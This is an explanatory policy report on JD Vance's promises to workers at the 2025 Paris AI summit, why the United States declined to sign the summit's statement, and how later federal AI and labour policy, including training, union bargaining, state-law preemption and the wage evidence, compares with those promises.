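# JD Vance's Pro-Worker AI Promises at the Paris Summit and the US Refusal to Sign

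## What Vance promised in Paris and what the United States did not sign

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris, in his first speech abroad as Vice President of the United States. He said that AI would make American workers more productive and would not replace them, and that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which some sixty other governments and bodies supported and which contained two short passages on work. What Vance said, why his government did not sign and whether workers have gained are separate questions with different evidence, so the refusal does not by itself show that he betrayed a promise to workers.

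France and India chaired the summit, the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. The first two meetings dealt mainly with safety, especially the risks from the most advanced models. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change of name to "action" as a shift in subject towards adoption and investment. France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30. Before Vance arrived, the organisers had already made the future of work one of the summit's five themes, which Frazier, Givens and colleagues (2025) went through on a Lawfare podcast, *Alexandra Reeve Givens, Courtney Lang, and Nema Milaninia*.

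### The speech

Vance made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. Finally, he said the administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path" for AI, so that the technology created jobs in the United States, but he did not define that phrase further.

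Vance spent most of the fifteen-minute speech on his first three points, with long passages on European internet law, energy and foreign adversaries. He discussed workers in a few sentences near the start and for about two minutes towards the end. Some of the press missed the remarks on workers. The Times of London, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, also counted four principles, but it split the point about bias and censorship in two and left out the one about workers.

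What Vance said about workers differs a good deal in how firmly it commits anyone. Some of it is promise, some is hope and some is prediction:

| What Vance said | Kind of statement | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will always center American workers in our AI policy" | Promise | Hard to test: no measure named |
| The administration will "fight for policies" that make workers more productive | Promise | Policies proposed or adopted |
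| America will have "the best trained workforce in the world", and schools will teach students to supervise AI tools | Promise | Training programmes, school courses and their results |
| Government, businesses and labour organisations have "an obligation to work together" | Promise, partly on behalf of others | Joint bodies or agreements that include unions |
| Workers will have a guaranteed "seat at the table" in major federal decisions | Promise | Who takes part when the government makes AI policy |
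| Workers will "reap the rewards with higher wages, better benefits" and safer communities | Expectation | Pay and benefits, compared with productivity |
| Companies that moved jobs abroad will look again at American labour | Expectation | Jobs brought back |
| AI "will never replace human beings" | Forecast | No date at which it could fail |
| The most immediate uses almost all supplement people's work | Forecast | How employers use AI in the first years |

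The promise of a seat at the table for workers is the firmest of these, since Vance used the word "guarantee". The transcripts differ on its scope. Roll Call has "all major policy decisions coming from the federal government", while the clip transcript in Grabien's *The Trump Administration Will Maintain a Pro Worker Growth Path for AI* has "all major AI policy decisions". Neither transcript is clearly more accurate. Roll Call keeps a slip of the tongue in the previous sentence that Grabien removes, but it also has Vance warning Europeans against "intrepidation", apparently a mistranscription of "trepidation". The context favours the narrower version. Vance introduced the guarantee with "To that end", directly after a sentence about AI creating new jobs and industries, and an AI summit would have been an odd place to promise workers a seat in every major federal decision, including those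 on defence or farm subsidies.

Even on the narrower reading, Vance did not say who would occupy the seat, whether unions would choose that person, or whether the seat came with a vote or only a chance to be heard. A place in Washington's discussions is also quite different from worker voice in the ordinary sense, which is the power of workers or their unions to influence how AI is chosen and used, including by their own employer.

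Vance was more careful about pay. He said the administration would fight for policies to raise productivity, but described higher pay for workers as something "we expect" to follow. He did not say how higher productivity would raise pay. Employers short of staff may bid wages up, unions may bargain for a share, or a government may tax the gains and pass them on. Without something of the kind, a company whose staff produce more can keep the difference as profit or cut its prices. Vance used his remark about a "worker-first approach to immigration" to argue that a well-trained workforce would draw back jobs that companies had sent overseas. He did not argue that having fewer foreign workers would make employers compete harder for American ones.

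Vance said AI would depend on "those who work with their hands", and on power plants and chip factories as well as programmers. That is a reason to expect new jobs in construction and manufacturing, but it does not settle what happens to paralegals or bookkeepers.

The two forecasts depend on the difference between augmentation, which is using AI to help a person do a job, and automation, which is using AI to do the work in the person's place. A nurse who corrects an AI's draft of a patient's notes has an augmented job, while a company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot has automated the work. The distinction is fairly clear for a single task but much less clear for a whole workforce. If software lets each lawyer in a firm review twice as many contracts, it augments the lawyers who stay, but the firm needs fewer lawyers unless clients bring in more work. So Vance could be right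 that early uses of AI supplement people's work, and some of those people could still lose their jobs.

The forecasts also cover different periods. The one about supplementing work covers only "almost all" of the "most immediate applications", not what later systems will do. The one containing "never" has no time limit, but it is unclear what would disprove it. A single job lost to AI would be enough if Vance meant that AI will not take anyone's job, but no ordinary round of layoffs would be if he meant that AI will not make people in general superfluous. In a March 2025 speech transcribed by The American Presidency Project, he returned to the theme but described what ought to happen, saying technology should be something that "enhances, rather than supplants, the value of labor".

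Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post*, just after the speech, that the passage on workers was one of its less predictable parts. Brundage thought Vance had sided with economic populism over the technology industry's wing of the right, but called the aim of keeping AI a tool "easier said than done" and knew of no plan to achieve it. The administration was only three weeks old, and Vance told the summit that it was still preparing an AI Action Plan, a national strategy that it published that July.

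### The Paris statement and its labour clauses

The United States did not sign the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The priority on labour is to encourage uses of AI that positively shape "the future of work and labour markets" and bring opportunities for sustainable growth.

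The statement's other passage on labour is among the steps for delivering on the priorities. Signatories recognised a need to improve their shared knowledge of AI's effects on jobs through a network of "Observatories", research bodies that would help governments anticipate changes in workplaces, training and education. They also aimed to use AI to foster productivity, skills, "quality and working conditions and social dialogue". Social dialogue is the usual international term for consultation and negotiation between governments, employers and workers' representatives. The phrase is the statement's closest reference to collective bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate pay and conditions.

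The Financial Times, in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, described the declaration's commitments as non-binding. The heading of the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) also classes the text as an "NBI", apparently short for non-binding instrument. The labour passages contain no deadline, budget or duty on any employer, so a government could have signed and done nothing for its workers without breaking a rule. CSIS found few concrete actions in the whole document and reported that the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague.

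The statement's labour clauses look similar to Vance's speech. Both favour higher productivity and better skills, and both give organised labour some part in the process. Vance's guarantee of a seat at the table was, on its face, the stronger commitment. The statement also proposed measuring AI's effect on jobs, and Vance offered nothing equivalent in Paris.

Published counts of the signatories vary. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, which makes 60. The Times reported 61 countries, and CSIS used the same number for countries and regional blocs together. The human resources magazine HRD gave 64 in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Whether the two regional bodies are counted explains a difference of two at most, so the lists behind the counts must also have differed, perhaps because some governments added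 their names late.

### Why Britain and the United States stayed out

Britain publicly explained why it did not sign. The prime minister's spokesman, quoted in The Times, said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris that day, so it is unlikely to have objected to sustainability itself. One person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", and a British source cited by PYMNTS, a business news site, mentioned language that the UK had been unable to change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with, and neither he nor the British sources mentioned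 labour.

The American reasons are harder to establish, because press reports from the day quote no comparable official explanation. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, for the German broadcaster DW, asked why the United States had declined and answered with lines about excessive regulation and ideological bias from Vance's speech. Those lines are official, but they are about regulation in general. Vance did not mention the statement in the policy passages of the speech.

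The Times reported, without giving a source, that the administration had pushed to remove the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" during the negotiations. An unnamed official from a signatory country, who was present for the talks, told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The two accounts are compatible, and CSIS included both, writing that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

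The dates are consistent with a dispute over wording. EU member governments had finished approving the text on 6 February, five days before Vance spoke. The version in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated a day later, still had both disputed words in its title, so any American effort to remove them had not succeeded by then. The objection was also new. The New York Times noted in *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025) that in 2023, under the previous administration, the United States had joined 27 other nations at Bletchley Park in promising to work together "in an inclusive manner".

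Anything beyond this is inference. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas looked for the American motive in Vance's speech, which put opportunity ahead of safety. Worldcrunch saw a country "going its own way". On the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Courtney Lang of ITI, a technology trade association, gave a more mundane explanation. Lang said the administration was new and had not yet written its AI policy, so nobody should have been surprised that it did not sign. This explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, but it does not explain why American negotiators would bother to contest particular words.

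Nothing in this record supports the claim that the United States refused to sign because of the labour language. Neither the reporting nor the commentary names the future of work, the observatories or social dialogue as a point of dispute, and the wording that reportedly did cause trouble appears mainly elsewhere in the text. The labour clauses are also consistent with what Vance said in his speech. However, the priority on work ends with the words "sustainable growth", so the labour language did contain some of the disputed vocabulary. Someone in Washington may also have disliked "social dialogue" without telling a reporter, but rejecting the whole document does not reveal the government's view of each clause. The United States passed up a weak commitment to study AI's effects on jobs, probably for reasons largely unrelated to labour.

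### New Delhi, a year later

The United States did sign the declaration at the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations backed it. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) instead counted 89 countries and the EU, including every G7 member. The declaration contained no concrete commitments. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) interpreted the American signature as part of a wider shift towards voluntary measures and faster innovation.

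Work is less prominent in the New Delhi framework, at least in its headings. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists themes that include economic growth, science, social empowerment and "human capital development". Human capital means people's skills and knowledge, so the heading closest to labour is about training. No heading covers job quality, working conditions or dialogue with unions. Training was also the part of the worker agenda that Vance described most concretely in Paris.

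The comparison rules out the explanation that the Trump administration would not sign a broad declaration alongside China and the Europeans, but it leaves others open. Washington may have preferred the New Delhi text, or may have found it easier to sign once it had published an AI strategy. Diplomacy could also have helped. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that India used the occasion to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. The revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) still contained the idea behind "inclusive", opening with the belief that AI's promise is best realised only when "its benefits are shared by humanity". If that sentence survived into the final version, the United States endorsed in New Delhi an idea very close to the one it had reportedly tried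 to remove in Paris.

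## What federal policy has done about each promise

By December 2026 the administration had done more to keep Vance's promise on training than his other promises, largely by steering existing grants towards AI. The named members of its two AI task forces included no union representatives. The administration had also tried several times to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, including rules that protect workers, but Congress had not passed a law to stop them.

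| Promise in Paris | Federal action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The best-trained workforce, and AI in schools | Education order of April 2025; worker section of the AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Guidance published; money mainly from existing grants |
| A seat at the table | AI education task force (2025); Super Intelligence Force (2026) | No union representative among the named members |
| Government, business and labour working together | Labour board left without a quorum; bargaining ended at many federal agencies | Quorum restored in December 2025; House voted that month to restore federal bargaining |
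| Policies that make workers more productive | Support for AI adoption; attempts to override state AI laws | Orders and proposals, but no preemption statute |
| American workers at the centre of AI policy | Repeal of the Biden AI order; White House legislative framework of March 2026 | Repeal complete; framework not enacted |

### Training

On 23 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris speech, Trump signed an executive order on AI education. The order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), set up a White House task force to plan a national AI competition for students and teachers. The task force was also to find companies, universities and non-profit groups to help produce AI lessons for schools, and to have the lessons ready within 180 days of announcing its first partners. The Education Secretary had 90 days to explain how schools could spend federal grants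 on AI tutoring and teaching materials.

The Labor Secretary's tasks included expanding registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with training to a recognised standard, in AI-related occupations. The order required "specific goals" for that growth but did not set a number. It also told the Secretary to encourage states to spend money from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, on AI skills. Most of these instructions concern young people, with references to youth formula funds, youth programmes and courses for high school students. The order mentions lifelong learners in its introduction but offers mid-career workers little beyond the apprenticeships and a search for good AI courses.

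The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, did more for adults. Its worker section is titled "Empower American Workers in the Age of AI", and in a news release the Department of Labor listed its tasks as spreading AI literacy, creating a hub to analyse AI's effect on the labour market, and piloting new ways to help workers. The plan also called on the department to use available discretionary money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. States were to receive guidance on using "rapid response" funds, which normally help workers caught in mass layoffs, to train people before they lose their jobs. These provisions assume that AI will displace some workers, which Vance had played down in his Paris forecasts.

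Under the plan, the Treasury was also to issue guidance clarifying that many AI courses could count as educational assistance under the tax code, Coppes reported in *White House Unveils AI Action Plan*, a summary for the charity Goodwill. An employer could then pay for a course without adding to the employee's tax bill.

Little of this is new money. A president cannot appropriate funds by executive order, and the April order refers repeatedly to "existing" programmes and discretionary funds and makes everything subject to the availability of appropriations. The Department of Labor's August 2025 guidance on AI literacy also relied on powers under the existing workforce law. A state that spends more of a fixed training grant on AI courses has less for courses in welding or nursing. That may be a sensible trade, but it doesn't increase how much training the government can pay for. The tax measure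 is a partial exception because it could reduce federal revenue if employers offered more training, though it clarifies existing law and does not create a new benefit.

The administration has also asked for less training money overall. In *America's Talent Strategy*, also from August 2025, the Department of Labor set out to expand apprenticeships and streamline federal job-training programmes, and endorsed the president's proposal to "Make America Skilled Again". Under that proposal, the administration asked Congress in its 2026 budget request to merge a group of workforce grants into one and cut their combined funding by about $1.6 billion.

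### Measuring the effect on jobs

The research hub is the part of the Action Plan closest to the "Observatories" in the Paris statement, an international network of bodies to study AI and jobs. The United States announced the national hub five months after declining to endorse that network. The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page describes a research laboratory that will combine public and private data on demand for jobs and skills, AI adoption, and its effect on productivity.

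Progress has been slow. The page quotes Keith Sonderling as acting Labor Secretary, a post he took in April 2026, so the department was still writing about the hub in the future tense at least nine months after the Action Plan. It is unclear whether the hub has published any findings since.

The hub's 41 founding partners have committed to share data and insights. They include AI developers (Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), large employers such as Amazon and Walmart, recruitment and staffing companies, and some non-profit groups. None is a union (Guild, despite its name, is a company that manages education benefits for employers). There is a practical reason to include these partners, because they hold data that the government lacks, such as job advertisements and payroll records. Unions could have contributed different evidence, such as how a new system changes the pace of work or who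 gets which shifts.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The department would publish the results. The reports would depend on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs, which are often hard to check. It is unclear whether the White House supports the bill.

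### A seat at the table

The White House asked the public for comments on the Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. Unions could respond like any company or private citizen, but that is much less than a guaranteed seat at the table. It is unclear whether they had a closer role in the drafting.

The April 2025 order limited the AI education task force to government officials, including the Labor Secretary, so it has no union representatives. The order told the secretary to work with employers, industry organisations, training providers and state and local workforce boards. Unions can take part through the workforce boards, which federal law already required to include labour representatives, but these boards mainly oversee local training and do not make national AI policy.

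Trump announced a second and more powerful body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026. It has a broad remit to coordinate federal policy on AI, which an executive order had just renamed "super intelligence" in official use. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, its four leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
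- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency
- Emil Michael, a senior technology official at the defence department
- Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management

Kupor's agency oversees the federal workforce, but it does so on behalf of the government as an employer.

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), from the news site Semafor, adds that the members include the defence and Treasury secretaries, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Vance, who had guaranteed workers a seat at the table. These reports name neither the Labor Secretary nor anyone from a union, though they may not give the full membership. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities.

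The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists groups the task force is to work with: consumers, public-interest organisations, religious groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not mention unions, but it is not exhaustive, so the task force may still consult them. In the week before the announcement, AI company executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei met Trump at the White House, and industry leaders signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls for advanced AI.

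### Working with labour organisations

Vance also said that government, businesses and labour organisations had an obligation to work together. Within two months of the speech, the administration made two of its largest decisions about unions. They are relevant to this promise because collective bargaining is the main legal means by which American workers can influence how their employer uses AI, though neither decision was a response to AI.

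The first concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which protects the right to organise at most private companies. On 27 January 2025, two weeks before the speech, Trump dismissed board member Gwynne Wilcox, leaving two members, one short of the three needed to decide cases. Wilcox returned briefly under a court order, but the board had no quorum for most of the year. Its regional offices could still investigate complaints and hold union elections, but an employer that appealed to the board could wait months for a ruling. If a company introduced scheduling software and refused to bargain over it, its union could file a complaint but would have struggled to get a final decision in 2025.

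The Senate restored the quorum on 18 December 2025 by confirming two new members. The third member David Prouty's term was due to end on 27 August 2026, so the board needed another appointment to keep three members after that date.

The second decision affected the government's own staff. On 27 March 2025 Trump signed an order that ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, on the ground that their work concerned national security. A 1978 law lets the president exclude agencies for that reason, and unions challenged this use of it in court. On 11 December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the bargaining rights by 231 votes to 195, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval.

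This order is more directly connected to AI, because the federal government is a very large employer that is adopting the technology. An agency that uses AI to process benefit claims would normally have to negotiate with its union over the effects on staff, such as retraining or reassignment. Where bargaining has ended, managers can decide those matters alone.

### Protection and pay

Vance did not promise specific protections against AI at work. His government had in fact already removed the main federal policy on the subject. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked the Labor Department to:

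- report on how well federal agencies could support workers displaced by AI
- publish principles and best practices for employers, in consultation with unions and workers, covering job losses, job quality and the collection of data on staff
- issue guidance that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work
- advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire

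The department published its principles for employers in May 2024 and a fuller set of best practices that October. The repeal removed the instruction to keep working on the subject and an explicit request to consult unions. It did not take away a legal right, because both documents were voluntary.

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a new order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requiring officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the old one. It also called for the plan that became the AI Action Plan.

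Enforcing rules against discrimination also depends on staffing. At Sonderling's confirmation hearing in July 2026, Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, said the Labor Department had fired most of the staff in the office that protects workers from discrimination by federal contractors (Freking, 2026, *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation*, Associated Press).

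No AI measure was attached to Vance's expectation of higher wages, but the department has changed general pay rules. In 2026 it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have given an estimated four million more salaried workers a right to overtime pay. A federal judge had already blocked the rule before Trump took office. The department was also working on a new test for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Murray argued that the test would let companies classify more people as contractors and pay them less.

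### Preemption of state AI laws

There is little federal law on AI at work, so states have written much of the new regulation. Preemption is the use of federal law or pressure to stop states from making or enforcing such rules. The administration says this would spare companies from fifty different sets of requirements.

The first attempt to block state AI laws was in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate's version instead tied the restriction to federal broadband funds, but on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* described unions turning to state legislatures in the weeks that followed. Oregon, for example, had recently passed a bill to stop AI systems from using the title "nurse".

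Republicans soon tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and by November they were circulating new language to do so, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Supporters had hoped to include it in that year's defence bill, but Congress left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order had two main measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The first was a new team under the attorney general whose only job would be to contest states' AI rules. The second would deny a state part of its federal broadband funding if its AI rules counted as "onerous", a condition much like the one the Senate had rejected five months earlier. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, so a state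 could keep its law if it was willing to fight in court and risk losing the funding.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) noted that the framework left out protections against AI-related discrimination and safety risks at work. The White House did ask Congress to outlaw the unauthorised use of AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, which would help actors and other performers.

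On 1 July the FTC, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement with a new legal theory. The theory builds on the December order's argument that a state law requiring an AI system to alter truthful answers would force its developer to deceive people. Under that argument, federal law overrides the state law because the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

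Colorado's AI Act, the leading target of this argument, shows what workers could lose. The state passed the law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including those about jobs. An employer that used AI to screen applicants would have had to assess the system for bias, tell applicants it was being used, and let rejected applicants appeal, with human review where feasible. Trump's December order criticised the law by name, suggesting that it could push AI systems to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups.

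The Justice Department and xAI, Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court. No court had ruled when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, several weeks before the original was due to take effect. The replacement relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators removed the stronger protections themselves. The lawsuits may have influenced them, but businesses in the state had also been asking for changes since 2024.

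The bills now in Congress are narrower than the executive actions. A June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The pair's FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave states free to regulate those who use AI, including employers.

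The ten-year moratorium could have suspended most of a law like Colorado's, including the duties on employers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could still make an employer test its hiring software for bias, but might find it harder to get the necessary information from the developer. Much would depend on how courts defined a developer, since some large employers build or adapt their own systems.

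Trahan proposed a further change on 19 November 2026. Under "floor preemption", federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep any rule that was more protective. Someone would still have to decide which rules were more protective, and a developer may see a rule that protects job applicants as only a burden. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was being rewritten along these lines for the new Congress, in which Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

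## Vance's case that growth and light regulation help workers, and how it changed

The administration argues that workers gain most when the government lets AI develop quickly, because growth raises output per worker and pay follows. Vance made this case most fully in March 2025. In a December 2026 speech, he still opposed slowing AI down but warned that AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves". The economic policies he named in that speech did not address how employers use AI.

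### The argument from growth

A month after Paris, Vance spoke to technology founders and investors. A journalist had seen in the Paris speech a tension between the technology optimists and the populists in Trump's coalition. Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, replied that he belonged to "both tribes" and that the two had a common enemy in cheap labour. In its strongest form, his argument has four steps:

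1. Light regulation, lower taxes and cheaper energy make it more profitable to invest in the United States.
2. Investment gives workers better tools, so each of them produces more.
3. Tariffs and tighter immigration make it harder for companies to rely on cheap labour, so they have to equip American workers and compete to hire them.
4. Wages rise, and American plants become productive enough to win back work that companies had sent abroad.

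The third and most distinctive step is Vance's claim that cheap labour is "a crutch that inhibits innovation". A company that can move its factory to a low-wage country, or hire low-paid immigrants at home, has less reason to buy a better machine. As evidence, he said productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported large amounts of cheap labour, citing Canada and Britain. This evidence is weak because the United States also had high immigration in recent decades, and its productivity grew faster than theirs.

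Vance's separate argument for bringing factories home was that places that make things also become good at designing them, whereas rich countries had assumed that they could keep product design and send the manufacturing elsewhere. By his reasoning, a country that loses a factory loses some of its future inventions as well as the jobs. He gave the example of American shipyards, which launched three Liberty ships every two days during the Second World War and now build about five commercial ships a year.

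He also rejected the idea that government payments could make up for lost work. He described a dinner in 2016 or 2017 where he told technology executives that losing a job takes away a person's sense of purpose as well as their income. One chief executive suggested that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would replace that sense of purpose. Vance told the story as a warning. If work matters for its own sake, his own policy would fail if it made the country richer but left many people without jobs, even if the government compensated them generously.

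The speech contained more policy than Vance's few sentences on workers in Paris. He promised tariffs, border enforcement, deregulation and more energy production. He also wanted to let companies deduct the full cost of equipment, research and new factories from their taxable income immediately instead of over many years. Congress enacted versions of all three deductions in July 2025. The deductions support the second step of the argument by making investment cheaper, but companies can claim them whether a machine helps a worker or replaces one.

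### Supporters of the Paris speech

Supporters of the Paris speech focused on the first step. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street, praised the speech for rejecting precautionary European regulation. It argued that heavy rules had left Europe without leading technology companies, and that the same mistake in America would hand influence to China. It listed job creation among AI's benefits but did not explain how workers would share in the growth.

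The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, paid more attention to workers. Richards (2025), a policy director there, quoted Vance as expecting higher wages and added that AI was already helping smaller companies increase their sales and hiring. Richards wanted regulators to rely mainly on existing laws and add rules only where the risk justified them. He also wanted Congress to set a single national strategy, because states such as Colorado and California were considering laws similar to Europe's.

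The case for light regulation is reasonable. A company that sells hiring software in fifty states may have to pay for several kinds of audit, which a small company can afford less easily than a large one. Lower compliance costs could therefore bring more competition and cheaper tools. But this argument is only about investment and productivity, and whether workers gain depends on what employers do next.

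### From productivity to pay

Suppose a company processes insurance claims for other businesses. It employs 100 people, each of whom handles 8 claims a day and earns $200 a day. The company then buys an AI system that makes everyone 25% more productive, so each person handles 10 claims. The number of jobs now depends on how much work comes in:

| Case | Claims a day | Staff needed | Daily wage bill at $200 each |
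|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 800 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Demand stays fixed | 800 | 80 | $16,000 |
| Demand grows by 25% | 1,000 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Demand grows by 50% | 1,200 | 120 | $24,000 |

If demand stays fixed, the company needs 20 fewer people and saves $4,000 a day, less the cost of the software. It could raise the remaining 80 workers' pay to $250 a day and have the same wage bill as before. But it doesn't have to, and anyone who threatens to leave over pay is competing with 20 former colleagues who need a job.

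Demand has to grow by 25%, as much as productivity, just to keep all 100 people employed. Even then the company has no particular reason to pay them more. Vance's argument works best in the last case, where the company has to find 20 more people. If experienced staff are scarce, it must offer higher pay to attract them, and it can pay up to $250 a day before the labour cost of each claim returns to its old level of $25.

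The company might attract the extra demand by cutting its prices, in which case customers receive some of the saving that could have gone into pay. Or it might take clients from a competitor, which then lays off staff. The industry as a whole can keep its workers only if total demand grows.

Vance's favourite historical example was a case of growing demand. He said that many people in the 1970s feared cash machines would replace bank tellers, but that the machines made tellers more productive, and that more people now work in customer service in finance than when the machines arrived. Tellers probably kept their jobs at first because each branch needed fewer of them, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more. But the number of tellers in the United States has fallen since about 2010, as customers have moved to online banking. Cash machines took over part of the teller's job,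 while online banking removed much of the need to visit a branch. AI could have either effect, depending on how much of a job it can take over.

Tighter immigration could help workers by reducing competition for jobs, but it could also encourage automation. In his speech, Vance mentioned the argument that a higher minimum wage leads McDonald's to install more ordering kiosks. He declined to take a side on the minimum wage, but said that companies innovating in the absence of cheap labour was "a good thing". Kiosks do work that cashiers used to do, so expensive labour may raise productivity by replacing people, which Vance had forecast AI would not do. The cashiers could still benefit if they found better jobs elsewhere, so his argument depends on new work appearing quickly enough and in places where they can take it.

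### Evidence on jobs and wages

Research gives some support to Vance's forecast that early uses of AI would mostly supplement people's work, though less so for young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University studied records from the payroll company ADP, which covers millions of American workers. They reported in August 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Pay had changed little, and the job losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks.

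The researchers tried to separate AI's effect from other causes, for example by accounting for shocks that affected a whole company. This rules out some other explanations, but the study was not an experiment, and technology companies were also recovering from a pandemic hiring boom. The pattern is still a problem for Vance's forecast, because AI may supplement an experienced programmer's work while the employer stops hiring beginners.

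Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. By the end of 2024, AI chatbots had changed neither pay nor hours by more than about 1% on average. Workers saved some time, but only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached them as higher earnings. This is direct evidence on the weakest step of Vance's argument, the link between higher productivity and higher pay. However, employers may take years to adjust pay, and Danish unions and employers negotiate it differently from American ones.

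Neither study found mass replacement of workers or the general rise in wages that Vance expected. Their data end in 2024 and mid-2025, before companies had access to the much more capable systems of 2026, so they test his forecast about immediate uses better than his claim that AI will "never" replace people.

Vance was already claiming success in bringing work back from abroad in March 2025. He cited 9,000 new jobs in the car industry and 10,000 in manufacturing in the previous month, along with announcements of new plants or production from Honda, Hyundai and Stellantis. One month of job figures is weak evidence of a trend, and companies can delay or cancel announced plans. In *JD Vance's Economic Populism Is Out of Step with American Workers*, an opinion article in the conservative magazine National Review, McGillis (2026) concluded 21 months later that Trump's tariffs had raised prices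 without reviving factory employment. That judgement cannot show whether AI will bring work back, but it does undercut one of the policies that Vance had said would make American plants competitive.

### Vance's later statements

In 2025 Vance's concerns about AI were mostly not economic. In a May podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), he used the example of bank tellers again and was more worried about how AI would affect people's relationships than about their jobs.

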